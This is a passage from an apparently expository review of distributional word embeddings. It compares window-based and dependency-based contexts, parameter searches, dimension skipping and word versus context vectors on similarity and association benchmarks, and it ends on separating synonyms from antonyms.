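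| Universal, enhanced | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.398 | 0.473 | 0.350 |

A random order would score about 0.38 in the first column and 0.50 in the second, because these are the proportions of similar pairs in the two tests. On Chiarello's pairs, the window-based vectors hardly distinguished similar words from related ones, while every set of dependency vectors did so fairly well.

The choice of dependency scheme makes little difference, and even that may come from the parsers, since the one for Stanford Dependencies had more training data. Most of the gain over the skip-gram window comes from which words count as context, rather than from labelling how they are linked. Switching from the window to unlabelled Stanford links raises the SimLex score by 0.118, and adding the labels raises it by only another 0.020. Verbs are an exception and do need the labels, presumably because it matters a great deal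 whether a noun is the subject or the object of a verb such as *discover*. The labels don't help with adjectives, perhaps because adjectives have few kinds of link.

Peirsman's *Word Space Models of Semantic Similarity and Relatedness* compared count vectors for the 10,000 most frequent nouns in 300 million words of Dutch newspaper text. One test checked whether a noun's nearest neighbour was a synonym, a co-hyponym or a word one step up or down in the Dutch part of EuroWordNet, a database like WordNet. Another compared the neighbours of 768 nouns with the words people named when they saw those nouns. The last column gives each model's highest F-score for any list of up to 100 neighbours. The F-score combines the share of neighbours that people had named with the share of named words that the model found.

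| Contexts | Nearest neighbour is similar | Nearest neighbour is an association | Best F-score for associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 51.2% | 44.3% | 0.111 |
| Window of 1 | 38.4% | 29.7% | 0.084 |
| Window of 3 | 40.5% | 35.0% | 0.120 |
| Window of 5 | 36.9% | 36.6% | 0.127 |
| Window of 10 | 32.7% | 38.9% | 0.122 |
| Window of 20 | 26.4% | 38.2% | 0.115 |

The dependency model is clearly the best at capturing similarity. It also does best on association when only the nearest neighbour is counted, probably because people often name a similar word as an association, such as *pepper* for *salt*. Peirsman's inspection suggested that the dependency model finds associations of this kind. It soon runs out of them, and windows of 3 to 20 words do better over longer lists of neighbours. The dependency model and the ten-word window each had about 300 or more correct nearest neighbours,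 but only 90 were the same.

### Grammar or just a narrower context

Dependency contexts are also narrow, because a word has few grammatical links and most of them lead to nearby words. Some of the improvement over a wide window could therefore come from leaving out distant words, and a window of two also does this without needing a parser. MacAvaney and Zeldes cannot rule this out, because they trained all their dependency vectors with skip-gram and tested only one window size for that method.

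Vulić, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) made the stricter comparison in *Automatic Selection of Context Configurations for Improved Class-Specific Word Representations*. They trained SGNS on about 8 billion words, using either a window of two or all dependency links as context. They also tried selected links, shown in the lower rows of the table. The figures are correlations with SimLex-999.

| Contexts | Adjectives | Verbs | Nouns | All |
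|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 2 | 0.604 | 0.307 | 0.501 | 0.464 |
| All dependency links | 0.574 | 0.389 | 0.492 | 0.464 |
| Links selected for adjectives | 0.671 | 0.348 | 0.504 | 0.449 |
| Links selected for verbs | 0.392 | 0.455 | 0.478 | 0.448 |
| Links selected for nouns | 0.581 | 0.327 | 0.535 | 0.489 |
| Links selected for all three | 0.616 | 0.402 | 0.519 | 0.506 |

The window of two words and the full set of grammatical links perform equally well overall. Using grammatical links raises the scores for verbs but slightly lowers them for adjectives and nouns. In a smaller experiment with 1.7 billion words, the score for adjectives fell much more, from 0.489 to 0.360.

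This is hard to reconcile with Melamud and colleagues' finding that dependency vectors did better on SimLex-999 than windows of 1, 5 and 10 words. But earlier experiments often found the best results for similarity at two to four words, so a window of two might have closed the gap there too. Window size would not explain every result, since Levy and Goldberg did include a window of two and still found that dependency vectors lean further towards similarity. Together, the results suggest that a well-chosen narrow window gives much of the benefit of grammatical relations, which reliably improve on it mainly for verbs.

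The selected links do better because many links carry no useful information for a given class of word. Vulić and colleagues sorted the links into 13 groups, trained vectors on each group alone and kept the groups that correlated at 0.2 or more with the ratings. Starting with all of these groups, they then removed one at a time, continuing only where the score did not fall. For nouns, this meant training 104 models instead of the 1,026 in the full search. Used alone, the links between adjectives and the nouns they modify scored 0.479 for adjectives but 0.058 for verbs, as expected, since adjectives do not modify verbs.

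In the smaller experiment, the researchers chose the links on one half of the SimLex pairs and tested them on the other half. Selection raised the scores by five or six points (hundredths of a correlation) over the best earlier type of context for each class. The table above is a weaker test because it scores the links on pairs already used to choose them. On the TOEFL questions, using the links for each class gave only one more correct answer than using the window of two. The same selections also raised scores in German and Italian by two to eight points, so they probably reflect something general about word classes and not only the English raters' judgments.

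### Counting with and without a parser

The doubts about parsing are stronger for count models. In *Large-scale evaluation of dependency-based DSMs* (distributional semantic models), Lapesa and Evert (2017) aimed to test dependency contexts fairly. They tried every combination of settings such as corpus, parser, weighting and compression, with 806,400 runs for contexts without labels and as many for contexts with labels. They compared the best robust settings with those of window models tuned in the same way in earlier work.

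| Task | Best window | Dependencies, no labels | Dependencies, labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL synonyms, % correct | 92.5 | 85.0 | 81.2 |
| Words from the same kind of event, % correct | 97.0 | 92.6 | 86.8 |
| WordSim-353, correlation | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Sorting 402 nouns into 21 classes, % purity | 69.0 | 69.6 | 71.9 |

Windows did better than dependency contexts on event knowledge and WordSim-353, but both tasks mostly concern association, so these results should not count against dependencies. Windows also answered six more of the 80 TOEFL questions correctly, which is more relevant because choosing a synonym is a test of similarity. Dependencies did better only in sorting nouns into classes, where the aim is to group co-hyponyms.

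Gamallo found the opposite on a much larger synonym test, with 23,509 questions made from WordNet. Count vectors with dependency contexts answered 75.5% correctly, against 67.6% for count vectors with a window of five. With SGNS, however, the dependency vectors did slightly worse than the window (68.2% against 70.5%), and for adjectives the SGNS window had the best score of all. (Gamallo also measured how many thesaurus synonyms each model finds. The dependency embeddings have exactly the same scores for nouns and verbs against three different standards, which must be a copying error, so the multiple-choice questions are safer evidence.)

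One likely reason for the disagreement is that Gamallo did not tune the window, while Lapesa and Evert compared dependencies with their best window model. Lapesa and Evert also compressed their vectors with SVD, whereas Gamallo kept the full counts but only for the few hundred most informative contexts of each word. Better similarity scores do not guarantee more synonyms. Levy and Goldberg describe the similar words in their vectors as co-hyponyms, which are members of the same category, like *Florida* and *Texas*. There is good reason to try dependency contexts when looking for other members of a category, but less reason when looking for synonyms.

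Lapesa and Evert found that the choice between similarity and association remains when contexts are based on grammatical relations. A context can follow one link or a chain of several, for example from *scientist* through *discovers* to *star*. Direct links were enough for the tasks on synonyms and noun classes, while the association tasks did better with chains of up to three or five links. Lengthening the chain thus has the same effect as widening a window.

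### Effects in other programs

Engineers care more about whether word vectors improve a working program than about how well they match ratings of word pairs. Melamud and colleagues tested their vectors in four programs, mostly on development data.

For dependency parsing, the vectors that do well on similarity worked best, and vectors from wide windows worked worst. This makes sense because parsing relies on information about which words can fill the same role. Melamud and colleagues rate the dependency vectors best overall, but the margins were small. At 50 dimensions, vectors from a window of one scored highest, at 88.9 against an average of 88.4.

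Named entity recognition means finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. When the training and test texts came from the same source, no type of context had a consistent advantage. When they came from different sources, the program scored 79.8 with dependency vectors, 79.3 with a window of one, 77.4 with a window of five and 71.8 without word vectors. Using word vectors therefore mattered more than the choice of context. MacAvaney and Zeldes found that windows generally scored higher than dependencies when the texts came from the same source, with windows between 0.881 and 0.893 and dependencies between 0.865 and 0.882.

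The type of context made almost no difference in coreference resolution, the task of working out, for example, that *she* and *the doctor* are the same person. In sentiment analysis, which sorts sentences into favourable and unfavourable, the best type of context depended on the length of the vectors. Joining two sets of vectors, such as one trained with a wide window and one with dependencies, sometimes helped slightly more than using longer vectors from one set, perhaps because a classifier can then use topic for one decision and grammatical role for another.

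Dependency contexts can also omit useful information. *Aspectuality Across Genre* (2020) compared them with word windows for classifying verbs, for example as states or events. Windows did slightly better on average. The paper attributes this to function words, the small grammatical words that windows include in large numbers, while dependency contexts consist overwhelmingly of content words such as nouns and verbs.

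### Why antonyms stay close

Labelling contexts with grammatical relations separates *coffee* from *cup*, because the two words fill different roles, but it does not separate *hot* from *cold*, which fill the same ones. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", where both adjectives have the same link to *water*. Neither scheme has a label to show that the two adjectives have opposite meanings.

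Conjunctions may add to the problem. Levy and Goldberg found that links through words like *and* were among the strongest contexts in their vectors. For example, *singing* was a top context for *dancing*, and *Superman* was one for *Batman*. They suggest that this helps explain why the vectors capture similarity, because words that people join with *and* tend to be of the same type and form. Opposites meet both conditions, and people often join them, as in "hot and cold" or "hot or cold".

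The vectors for "hot" and "cold" become more alike when both adjectives are joined to the same third word, as in "hot and dry" and "cold and dry". As with word windows, the phrase "hot and cold" does not have this effect by itself. Results from Vulić and colleagues provide some evidence that conjunctions are not mainly harmful. In their smaller experiment, adjectives scored highest, at 0.546, when the contexts combined links to the nouns they modify with links through conjunctions. People had given opposites very low ratings on that test, so including conjunctions should have lowered the score if they did little except make the vectors of opposites more alike.

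The difficulty is especially clear in the third type of context that Melamud and colleagues tested, which uses the words that could replace a target instead of the words around it. For *love* in "I love my job", they give the example list *quit* with a weight of 0.5, *love* with 0.3, and *hate* and *lost* with 0.1 each. A language model, a program that estimates how likely each word is in a given place, produces the list from the surrounding words alone. It would therefore produce the same list for "I hate my job", so such sentences give *love* and *hate* identical contexts. Of the context types tested, substitutes seemed the most likely to give a word neighbours with the same function. The neighbours of *playing*, for example, were *singing*, *rehearsing*, *performing*, *composing* and *running*, which all have the same ending. On the TOEFL synonyms, though, substitutes were the only type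 of context whose results differed clearly from the rest.

Even so, the substitute vectors had the best sentiment score at 50 dimensions, in a task where confusing *love* with *hate* should badly hurt performance. Two vectors with a high cosine can still differ slightly, and a trained classifier can give a lot of weight to that small difference.

The argument so far is theoretical, but there are some direct measurements. *The Linguistic Structure of Dependency-Conditioned Embeddings* (2026) lists the nearest neighbours of words under one grammatical relation at a time, using two versions of SGNS and two of PPMI. For adjectives that modify a noun, all four methods gave *light* as the nearest neighbour of *heavy* and *early* as the nearest neighbour of *late*. Three of the four gave *soft* as the nearest neighbour of *hard* in its physical sense. These are a few chosen words, but they are the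 pairs for which the argument predicts trouble.

Evert (2016), in *CogALex-V Shared Task*, measured the problem on a larger scale, with count models built from dependency links in a web corpus of 9.5 billion words. The models were good at telling related word pairs from random ones, with an F-score of 77.9%. Because the words in synonym, antonym, hypernym and part pairs all lie fairly close together, Evert did not expect distance alone to separate the four relations and trained a classifier to do so. Its average F-score over the four was 29.6%, and a later version reached 32.0%.

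The tuning may explain part of the low score. Evert chose the settings by how well the models rejected random pairs, and suspects that this removed information about the type of relation. The average also includes hypernyms and parts, not only antonyms. Neither of these two results compares dependency contexts with a window, so they are evidence that antonyms remain close, but not that grammar brings them closer than a window does. MacAvaney and Zeldes, and Vulić and colleagues, could have tested this with their SimLex scores, but they divide the pairs by part of speech, not by relation.

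### Parser errors, sparse data and other languages

Some parser mistakes affect the vectors. In Levy and Goldberg's dependency vectors, the neighbours of *Turing* were *Pauling*, *Hotelling*, *Heting*, *Lessing* and *Hamming*. Levy and Goldberg suspect that the program that labels parts of speech sometimes mistook these surnames for verb forms ending in *-ing*. Most of the names are still those of scientists, so the mistake did limited damage.

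Ordinary differences in parser accuracy seem to matter little. Lapesa and Evert found that choosing between two parsers had almost no effect. Gamallo built the same count model with two parsers, one that attached about 89% of words to the right head and a simpler one that attached 83%. The results did not differ significantly except on the analogy questions. Random mistakes probably cancel out over billions of words. But both comparisons used English and parsers that were right most of the time, so the findings may not hold for a parser that gets about half the links wrong.

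Sparse data is a more serious problem. Because each combination of word and label is a separate context, Levy and Goldberg had over 900,000 contexts for about 175,000 words, even after discarding everything that occurred fewer than 100 times. Parsing also produces fewer word-context pairs than a window does. From the same text, Vulić and colleagues got 3.2 billion pairs with all dependency links and 6.0 billion with a window of two. Lapesa and Evert's labelled models needed 100,000 contexts, the most they tried, on every task, while 5,000 were enough for their unlabelled models on synonyms.

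This makes rare words difficult, although grammar can also help with them. *Using dependency parsing for few-shot learning in distributional semantics* (2022) gives the example of someone who meets the rare word *conflagration* in a sentence where it is grammatically linked to *destroyed*. That link is more informative than most of the nearby words. The paper describes a 2019 model that keeps a single vector for each context word and represents each type of link by a matrix. Sparse data should be less of a problem for such a model, because everything it learns about *destroyed* applies to every link in which the verb occurs.

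Most of the evidence comes from English, and Gamallo warns against extending the conclusions to other languages, though the Dutch, German and Italian results above are encouraging. *Robust Cross-lingual Hypernymy Detection using Dependency Context* (2018) found that dependency contexts were better than windows on average at recognising that a word in one language names a wider category than a word in another, although one version did worse in Russian. For German, Lapesa and Evert cite one experiment where grammatical relations helped with synonyms and WordSim-353, and another where they made no difference on a task about verbs with particles.

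All these languages have good parsers, which depend on large collections of sentences that linguists have annotated by hand. For a language without such a collection, Universal Dependencies offers a common set of labels but no sentences to train a parser on, so a narrow window is the practical choice. Where a parser exists, training the vectors is quick. Vulić and colleagues needed 179 minutes with a window of two, 104 minutes with all grammatical links, and 14 to 41 minutes with selected links, but those times don't include parsing the 75 million sentences first.

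## Large parameter searches: window size, dimensionality and which vectors are compared

An experiment that varies only the window size measures its effect for one choice of the other settings. If the best window size depends on, for example, whether the vectors are compressed, two experiments can find different best sizes, each correct for the models tested. Researchers can check for such dependence by building a model for every combination of settings.

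Lapesa, Evert and Schulte im Walde (2014), in *Contrasting Syntagmatic and Paradigmatic Relations*, ran a large parameter search on count vectors. They tested every combination of three English corpora, five window sizes from 1 to 16 words, seven ways to weight the counts, four ways to rescale the weights, two distance measures and several other settings. This gave 33,600 models without compression. They then compressed each model with SVD in 15 ways, keeping between 100 and 900 dimensions and skipping the first 0, 50 or 100, which produced another 504,000 models. The 537,600 runs took about four weeks on a computer cluster.

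To make sense of so many scores, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts a model's accuracy from its settings. For two settings, it would be

$$\text{accuracy}\approx m+a_i+b_j+g_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the average accuracy, $a_i$ is the average effect of window size $i$, and $b_j$ is the average effect of skipping $j$ dimensions. The interaction $g_{ij}$ is the extra gain or loss when those two values occur together. If every interaction were zero, one could find the best value of each setting separately. The full formula has a term for each setting and each pair of settings, and explained 75% to 93% of the variation in accuracy.

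### Word triples from priming experiments

The test words came from priming experiments, which measure how much faster people recognise a word after seeing a related one. Each item has a target word, such as *cold*, a related word, such as *hot*, and an unrelated word. A model is right if it places the related word closer to the target than the unrelated one, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Relation | Example | Triples | Best window without SVD | Best window with SVD | Effect of skipping the first dimensions |
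|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | *frigid*, *cold* | 436 | 1 | 4 | Helps |
| Co-hyponyms | *table*, *chair* | 159 | 1 | 4 | Almost none |
| Antonyms | *hot*, *cold* | 135 | 1 | 8 | Harms |
| Words from a set phrase | *help*, *wanted* | 233 | 4 | 4 to 8 | Does not help |
| Parts of an event | *trial*, *judge* | 402 | 8 | 16 | Helps |

The results without SVD match the usual advice. A window of one is best for all three paradigmatic relations, and the syntagmatic relations need wider windows. With SVD, the best window is wider for nearly every relation, including synonyms.

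The four-word figure for SVD is an average over all the compressed models, though, two thirds of which skip some dimensions. When the models skip none, a window of two words is best for the paradigmatic relations, and accuracy falls as the window widens. When they skip 50 or 100, accuracy keeps rising up to a window of four or eight. Whether synonyms appear to need a narrow window therefore depends on how many dimensions the models skip.

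Lapesa and colleagues suggest that the first SVD dimensions hold general information about topic. SVD orders dimensions by how much the counts vary along them, and a text's subject strongly affects which words occur in it. Once those dimensions are removed, a wide window can add evidence about similar words without topic outweighing it.

Their own results for events make this explanation doubtful. *Trial* and *judge* share a topic but are not similar, so removing topic should make them harder to match, yet skipping 50 dimensions considerably improved accuracy on such pairs. Word frequency is another possible explanation. *Effects of Pre- and Post-Processing on type-based Embeddings in Lexical Semantic Change* (2021) reports that Mu and Viswanath found information about word frequency in the strongest directions of finished vectors. If the first dimensions mostly record frequency, removing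 them could help with both kinds of relation.

Antonyms behave partly like syntagmatic pairs. With SVD, they do best with a wider window and all the dimensions, which Lapesa and colleagues link to the tendency of opposites to occur together, as in "short and long". Without SVD, though, a window of one is best for antonyms too.

One general setting, with a four-word window, 900 dimensions and none skipped, worked well for every relation. Its accuracy ranged from 91.3% for events to 99.2% for antonyms. The researchers also chose separate settings for paradigmatic and syntagmatic relations, but the difference in accuracy was small and not always in the expected direction. On event triples, the paradigmatic setting, which had the narrower window, scored 94.8% and the syntagmatic one 92.5%. Once the other settings are good, the choice between four and eight words makes little difference on this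 test.

These high scores depend heavily on the task. A model only has to place *hot* closer to *cold* than an unrelated word is, so it could get every synonym and antonym right while placing both at the same distance. Lapesa and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a model can tell one relation from another. Across all the SVD models, mean accuracy was 94.3% for antonyms and 88.2% for synonyms. The two sets contain different words, so this does not prove that antonyms are closer than synonyms, but it does show that antonyms usually stay closer than unrelated words across the settings tested.

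### The same search on standard tests

Later in 2014, Lapesa and Evert ran the same grid on more familiar tests in *A Large Scale Evaluation of Distributional Semantic Models*. For each test, they used the fitted formula to choose a robust setting, one whose values do well on average across the other settings. The table compares the robust setting's score with the best single run of any compressed model.

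| Test | Window | Dimensions kept | Dimensions skipped | Robust setting | Best single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL synonyms, % correct | 2 | 900 | 100 | 92.5 | 98.7 |
| Rubenstein and Goodenough's 65 pairs, correlation | 4 | 500 | 50 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| WordSim-353, correlation | 8 | 300 | 50 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Sorting 402 nouns into 21 classes, purity | 4 | 300 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Sorting 44 nouns into 6 classes, purity | 2 | 300 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

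The best window is narrow for synonyms and wide for WordSim-353, which mostly measures association. This agrees with the experiments that changed only the window, although widening it from four words to eight improved WordSim-353 results only slightly.

The last column shows the danger of a large search. With half a million attempts at sorting 44 nouns, some model will get nearly all of them right by luck. The best run on WordSim-353 used a 16-word window and Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between two vectors dimension by dimension. But Manhattan distance did clearly worse than cosine on average, so copying that run's settings would probably produce worse vectors.

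Window size also mattered less overall than how the model weights the counts, how it rescales those weights and how it measures distance. The strongest interaction, between weighting and rescaling, explained 8.7% of the variation in scores on WordSim-353. The interaction between window and rescaling explained 1.0%. Results from comparing windows under poor weighting may therefore not apply to well-made vectors.

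The settings Lapesa and Evert recommend for sorting nouns and for general use differ only in that the general one skips the first 50 dimensions. Comparing their results therefore isolates the effect of skipping dimensions, although Lapesa and Evert don't comment on it. Skipping them raises accuracy on the TOEFL questions from 75% to 90%, or from 60 correct answers to 72, and the correlation with WordSim-353 from 0.64 to 0.68. But purity falls on all three of the smaller noun sets, for instance from 0.98 to 0.90 on a set of 83 nouns, and stays at 0.67 on the largest.

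The first dimensions seem to hold broad distinctions, which separate birds from tools but help little in choosing a word's synonym from four candidates. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this. It builds on the result that word2vec vectors with $d$ dimensions correspond to the $d$ strongest directions of a normalised co-occurrence matrix, which is close to the PMI matrix when words occur together about as often as chance predicts. Each added dimension contributes a finer distinction.

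### More dimensions and more text

Longer vectors are usually better up to a point, but changing the length does not reliably shift the balance between similarity and association. Lapesa and colleagues found that 900 dimensions worked best for both paradigmatic and syntagmatic relations, even though later dimensions might add finer distinctions that help more with similarity. In the later study, 300 dimensions were enough for WordSim-353 but too few for the TOEFL questions.

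The amount of text seems to affect this balance. Sahlgren and Lenci (2016), in *The Effects of Data Size and Frequency Range on Distributional Semantic Models*, trained seven models on the first 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of a web corpus, always with a window of two. The table gives correlations with SimLex-999 (similarity) and MEN (relatedness) for three of the models. One SVD model keeps only the first 200 dimensions, and the other drops those and keeps the next 2,800.

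| Words of text | SGNS, SimLex | SGNS, MEN | First 200 dimensions, SimLex | First 200 dimensions, MEN | Next 2,800 dimensions, SimLex | Next 2,800 dimensions, MEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 10 million | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 100 million | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 1 billion | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

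With SGNS, the last tenfold increase in text raised the score on MEN by 0.14 but on SimLex-999 by only 0.01. All seven models gained more on MEN than on SimLex-999 from this increase. Beyond about 100 million words, more text of the same kind thus mainly improves how well the vectors capture association. This may be why the 2025 GloVe vectors do no better on SimLex-999 than skip-gram did in 2014.

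The model without the first 200 dimensions scores 0.13 higher on SimLex-999 with a corpus of a billion words, and 0.08 higher on MEN, than the model that keeps only those 200. This is weaker evidence for skipping the first dimensions than Lapesa and Evert's comparison, because the better model also has 14 times as many dimensions.

However, skipping dimensions hurts performance on rare words. For words that occur at most 728 times in a billion, the model without the first 200 dimensions averaged 10.9 across the tests, the lowest score of the seven models and below even plain counts (12.6). Skipping only the first 100 raised the average to 16.6, while CBOW reached 27.1. Sahlgren and Lenci suggest that the dimensions with the most variance are the most important for rare words. A rare word has few contexts, so its counts may support only a broad judgement about it.

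### Word vectors and context vectors

Most users of SGNS discard its context vectors and so lose one of the two comparisons it allows. Comparing the word vectors of *coffee* and *cup* measures how much their contexts overlap, while comparing the word vector of *coffee* with the context vector of *cup* measures how strongly the two words occur together. This is because training moves the dot product of those two vectors towards the words' PMI.

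Some users add the two vectors of each word, as GloVe's software does by default. Levy and colleagues worked out what this does to the cosine. If every vector has length 1 before the addition, the cosine of words $x$ and $y$ becomes

$$\frac{\vec{w}_x\cdot\vec{w}_y+\vec{c}_x\cdot\vec{c}_y+\vec{w}_x\cdot\vec{c}_y+\vec{c}_x\cdot\vec{w}_y}{2\sqrt{\vec{w}_x\cdot\vec{c}_x+1}\,\sqrt{\vec{w}_y\cdot\vec{c}_y+1}}$$

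The first two terms in the numerator measure shared contexts, and the last two measure co-occurrence. Adding the vectors mixes the two measures in fixed proportions, so a user who wants only one of them should compare the vectors separately.

Torabi Asr, Zinkov and Jones (2018), in *Querying Word Embeddings for Similarity and Relatedness*, tested this with skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia. They used SimLex-999 for similarity and data from an experiment for association. People in the experiment saw the name of an object, such as *house*, and were told to name things related to it but not similar to it. This gave 1,169 pairs, each scored by how many people gave the response. The table shows correlations for vectors with 300 dimensions.

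| What the cosine compares | SimLex-999, window 3 | SimLex-999, window 10 | Related responses, window 3 | Related responses, window 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word with word | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Word with context | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Context with word | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sums of both vectors | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Comparing the two words' word vectors works best for similarity, while comparing the first word's word vector with the second word's context vector works best for association. At a window of 3, this choice changed the SimLex-999 score by 0.10, while widening the window from 3 to 10 changed it by only 0.03. The choice mattered less at the wider window, presumably because the word vectors already captured more association. Going from 100 to 300 dimensions raised the scores on both tests.

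The correlations for association are all low, partly because nearly every pair on that list is related, so a model has to rank degrees of relatedness. The difference between word and context vectors is easier to see in their lists of neighbours. For *house*, the nearest word vectors included *mansion*, *farmhouse* and *cottage*, while the nearest context vectors included *family*, *fireplace* and *kitchen*, but also *barn* and *residence*. For *car*, the 100 nearest word vectors included only one of the responses people had given, *tires*. The 100 nearest context vectors also included *driver*, *driving* and *steering wheel*.

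Torabi Asr and colleagues also argue that the second and third rows of the table capture the direction of an association. People who see *stork* often think of *baby*, but the reverse is rare. An ordinary cosine is the same in both directions, but the cosine of a word vector and a context vector can change when the words swap roles.

There is a simpler explanation for the gap between the two rows. PMI is the same in both directions if the window is symmetric, so the ideal products should not differ at all. But word2vec raises the frequencies of contexts to the power 0.75 when it draws negative samples. Working this through Levy and colleagues' smoothed version of PMI, the ideal product for cue $a$ and response $b$ exceeds the one with the roles swapped by

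$$\tfrac14\log\frac{\#(b)}{\#(a)}$$

This favours common responses, and people probably name common words more readily. Cosine ignores vector length, so the formula is only a rough guide. GloVe has no such smoothing, however, and when Torabi Asr and colleagues repeated the test with it, the two directions scored about the same. Comparing a word vector with a context vector still did better than comparing two word vectors for association (0.22 against 0.15 at a window of three) and worse for similarity (0.13 against 0.25).

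### Eight models and nineteen sets of ratings

Association covers many different relations, and a model might capture some of them better than others. Brown, Yee and colleagues examined this in *Investigating the Extent to which Distributional Semantics Models Capture a Broad Range*, using 19 sets of human ratings. Nine concern similarity, including similarity of use, shape and colour. Most of the others concern particular relations, such as an action and its instrument (*stir*, *spoon*) or a place and the people found there (*airport*, *pilot*). They tested eight kinds of model: PPMI, GloVe, and skip-gram and CBOW, each with word vectors, context vectors or the average of both. Using windows of 2, 7 and 13 words and varying a few other settings gave 96 models, 12 of which failed completely.

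Skip-gram with word vectors and a short or medium window did best on similarity. The top ten results on the other relations all came from GloVe. Brown and colleagues found that the kind of model mattered more than window length for events and actions, where they had expected long windows to help. GloVe with a short window did better on these relations than skip-gram or CBOW with a long one.

Two features of the experiment may explain much of this. First, GloVe weights nearby words more heavily. In a window of 13, the two nearest words on each side get nearly half the weight, so changing the window size has little effect. Second, Brown and colleagues trained GloVe and PPMI on whole documents, but skip-gram and CBOW on separate sentences. Much of the corpus consisted of film subtitles, which have short sentences, and the researchers had removed stop words, so a skip-gram window of 13 can seldom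 have been full. GloVe and PPMI could also count words from the next sentence, a practice that lowered similarity scores in Lison and Kutuzov's subtitle experiment. GloVe's lead on events could therefore come from training on more distant context.

GloVe may also do better on events and actions because it adds the context vectors to the word vectors, which brings in co-occurrence information. Averaging the two vectors improved skip-gram and CBOW there, but not enough to match GloVe, and Brown and colleagues have no explanation for the rest of the gap.

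All the models had some failures in common. People rate *food* as very likely at a *birthday* party, but the cosine of the two words is low because *food* also appears in many texts that have nothing to do with birthdays. This problem doesn't arise with *wedding* and *bride*, because each word strongly suggests the other. Verb similarity was also difficult, even though Brown and colleagues had removed all the antonyms from the verb lists. One cause is verbs like *make* and *give*, which mean little in phrases such as "make a comment". For one of the best models, leaving out pairs containing any of six such verbs raised the correlation on the SimLex-999 verbs from 0.30 to 0.39.

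### What one can change without retraining

Most people download pretrained vectors, so they can't choose the window or the corpus. They often can't compare word vectors with context vectors either, because the context vectors are usually missing. They can still change how much weight each direction in the vectors gets.

Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2018), in *Uncovering divergent linguistic information in word embeddings*, do this with a single number, $\alpha$. Let $X$ be the matrix with one word vector in each row. They find the main directions of the vectors by writing $X^{\top}X=Q\Lambda Q^{\top}$, where the columns of $Q$ are the directions and the diagonal of $\Lambda$ holds the strength $\lambda_i$ of each, then replace $X$ with

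$$X'=XQ\Lambda^{\alpha}$$

The last multiplication changes the length of the column for direction $i$ from $\lambda_i^{1/2}$ to $\lambda_i^{\alpha+1/2}$. With $\alpha=0$, the cosines don't change. With $\alpha=-0.5$, all directions count equally, and with lower values the strongest directions count least. Using a negative $\alpha$ is therefore a gradual version of skipping the first dimensions. The researchers tried values from −1 to 1 on three well-known sets of vectors.

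| Vectors | SimLex-999, original | SimLex-999, best | Best $\alpha$ | MEN, original | MEN, best | Best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.442 | 0.478 | −0.70 | 0.770 | 0.781 | −0.30 |
| GloVe | 0.407 | 0.515 | −0.85 | 0.801 | 0.840 | −0.45 |
| fastText | 0.505 | 0.516 | −0.25 | 0.836 | 0.841 | −0.15 |

Weakening the strong directions raises scores on both lists, and the best setting for similarity weakens them more. Artetxe and colleagues chose each $\alpha$ on the same pairs they report, which inflates the results slightly, but tuning a single number can hardly account for GloVe's gain of 0.11 on SimLex-999. That gain is more than twice what Sarkar and Howard got with CBOW by choosing the best of a hundred window sizes. It also removes fastText's lead of almost 0.10 over GloVe. So a model's score on SimLex-999 depends partly on how its vectors weight information that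 other models also contain.

A cruder method subtracts the average vector from every word vector and then removes the few strongest directions altogether. Given Sahlgren and Lenci's results, it would be wise to check rare words first.

Another option is to keep the same vectors but replace cosine with neighbour rank, the position of one word in the other's list of nearest neighbours. Rank did better than distance on every test in both large searches. The gain was largest on human ratings, while on the TOEFL questions rank made almost no difference with compressed vectors. Rank can differ by direction, so *food* could be high on the list for *birthday* even if *birthday* is far down the list for *food*. The drawback is that the program has to compare each word with the whole vocabulary.

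These adjustments matter most when a program uses cosines directly. Artetxe and colleagues tested two programs that score how similar two sentences are. One takes the cosine between the sentences' average word vectors, and adjusting the GloVe vectors raised its correlation with human scores from 0.645 to 0.690. The other is a neural network, which can reweight the directions itself as it learns from examples, and its correlation rose only from 0.749 to 0.764.

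None of these methods uses information about which words are opposites. The only hint that they might help separate synonyms from antonyms is that skipping dimensions made Lapesa and colleagues' models slightly better at recognising synonyms and slightly worse at recognising antonyms as related. But with well-chosen settings, a model that skipped 50 dimensions still placed the antonym closer than the unrelated word in all but one of the 135 triples.

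## Training with synonym and antonym lists or patterns

Changing the window, the grammatical contexts or the number of dimensions leaves *hot* close to *cold*. The text may still contain enough information to separate them, since the people in Charles and Miller's experiment could sort the contexts of antonyms. A program might separate them too if it counted only the right context words. Where the text isn't enough, a program can use a dictionary.

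### Verbs near an adjective

Scheible, Schulte im Walde and Springorum (2013), in *Uncovering Distributional Differences between Synonyms and Antonyms in a Word Space Model*, looked for context words that help tell synonyms from antonyms in German. They reasoned that the noun next to an adjective helps little, because anyone who can be unhappy can also be happy. They expected nearby verbs to help more, because an unhappy man and a sad man both cry or moan, while a happy man smiles or sings.

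One study used 97 pairs of synonyms and 97 pairs of antonyms, all adjectives that people had rated as strong examples. The vectors came from counts of the words within five places of each adjective in 880 million words of web text, with separate vectors for verbs, nouns, adjectives and adverbs. A simple classifier learned a cosine cut-off and labelled pairs above it synonyms and pairs below it antonyms. With verbs alone, it was right for 66.5% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. In another test, the classifier compared a word's cosine with its synonym to its cosine with its antonym, using only contexts in which both adjectives described the same nouns. Accuracy was 70.6% with verbs and only 53.6% with nouns.

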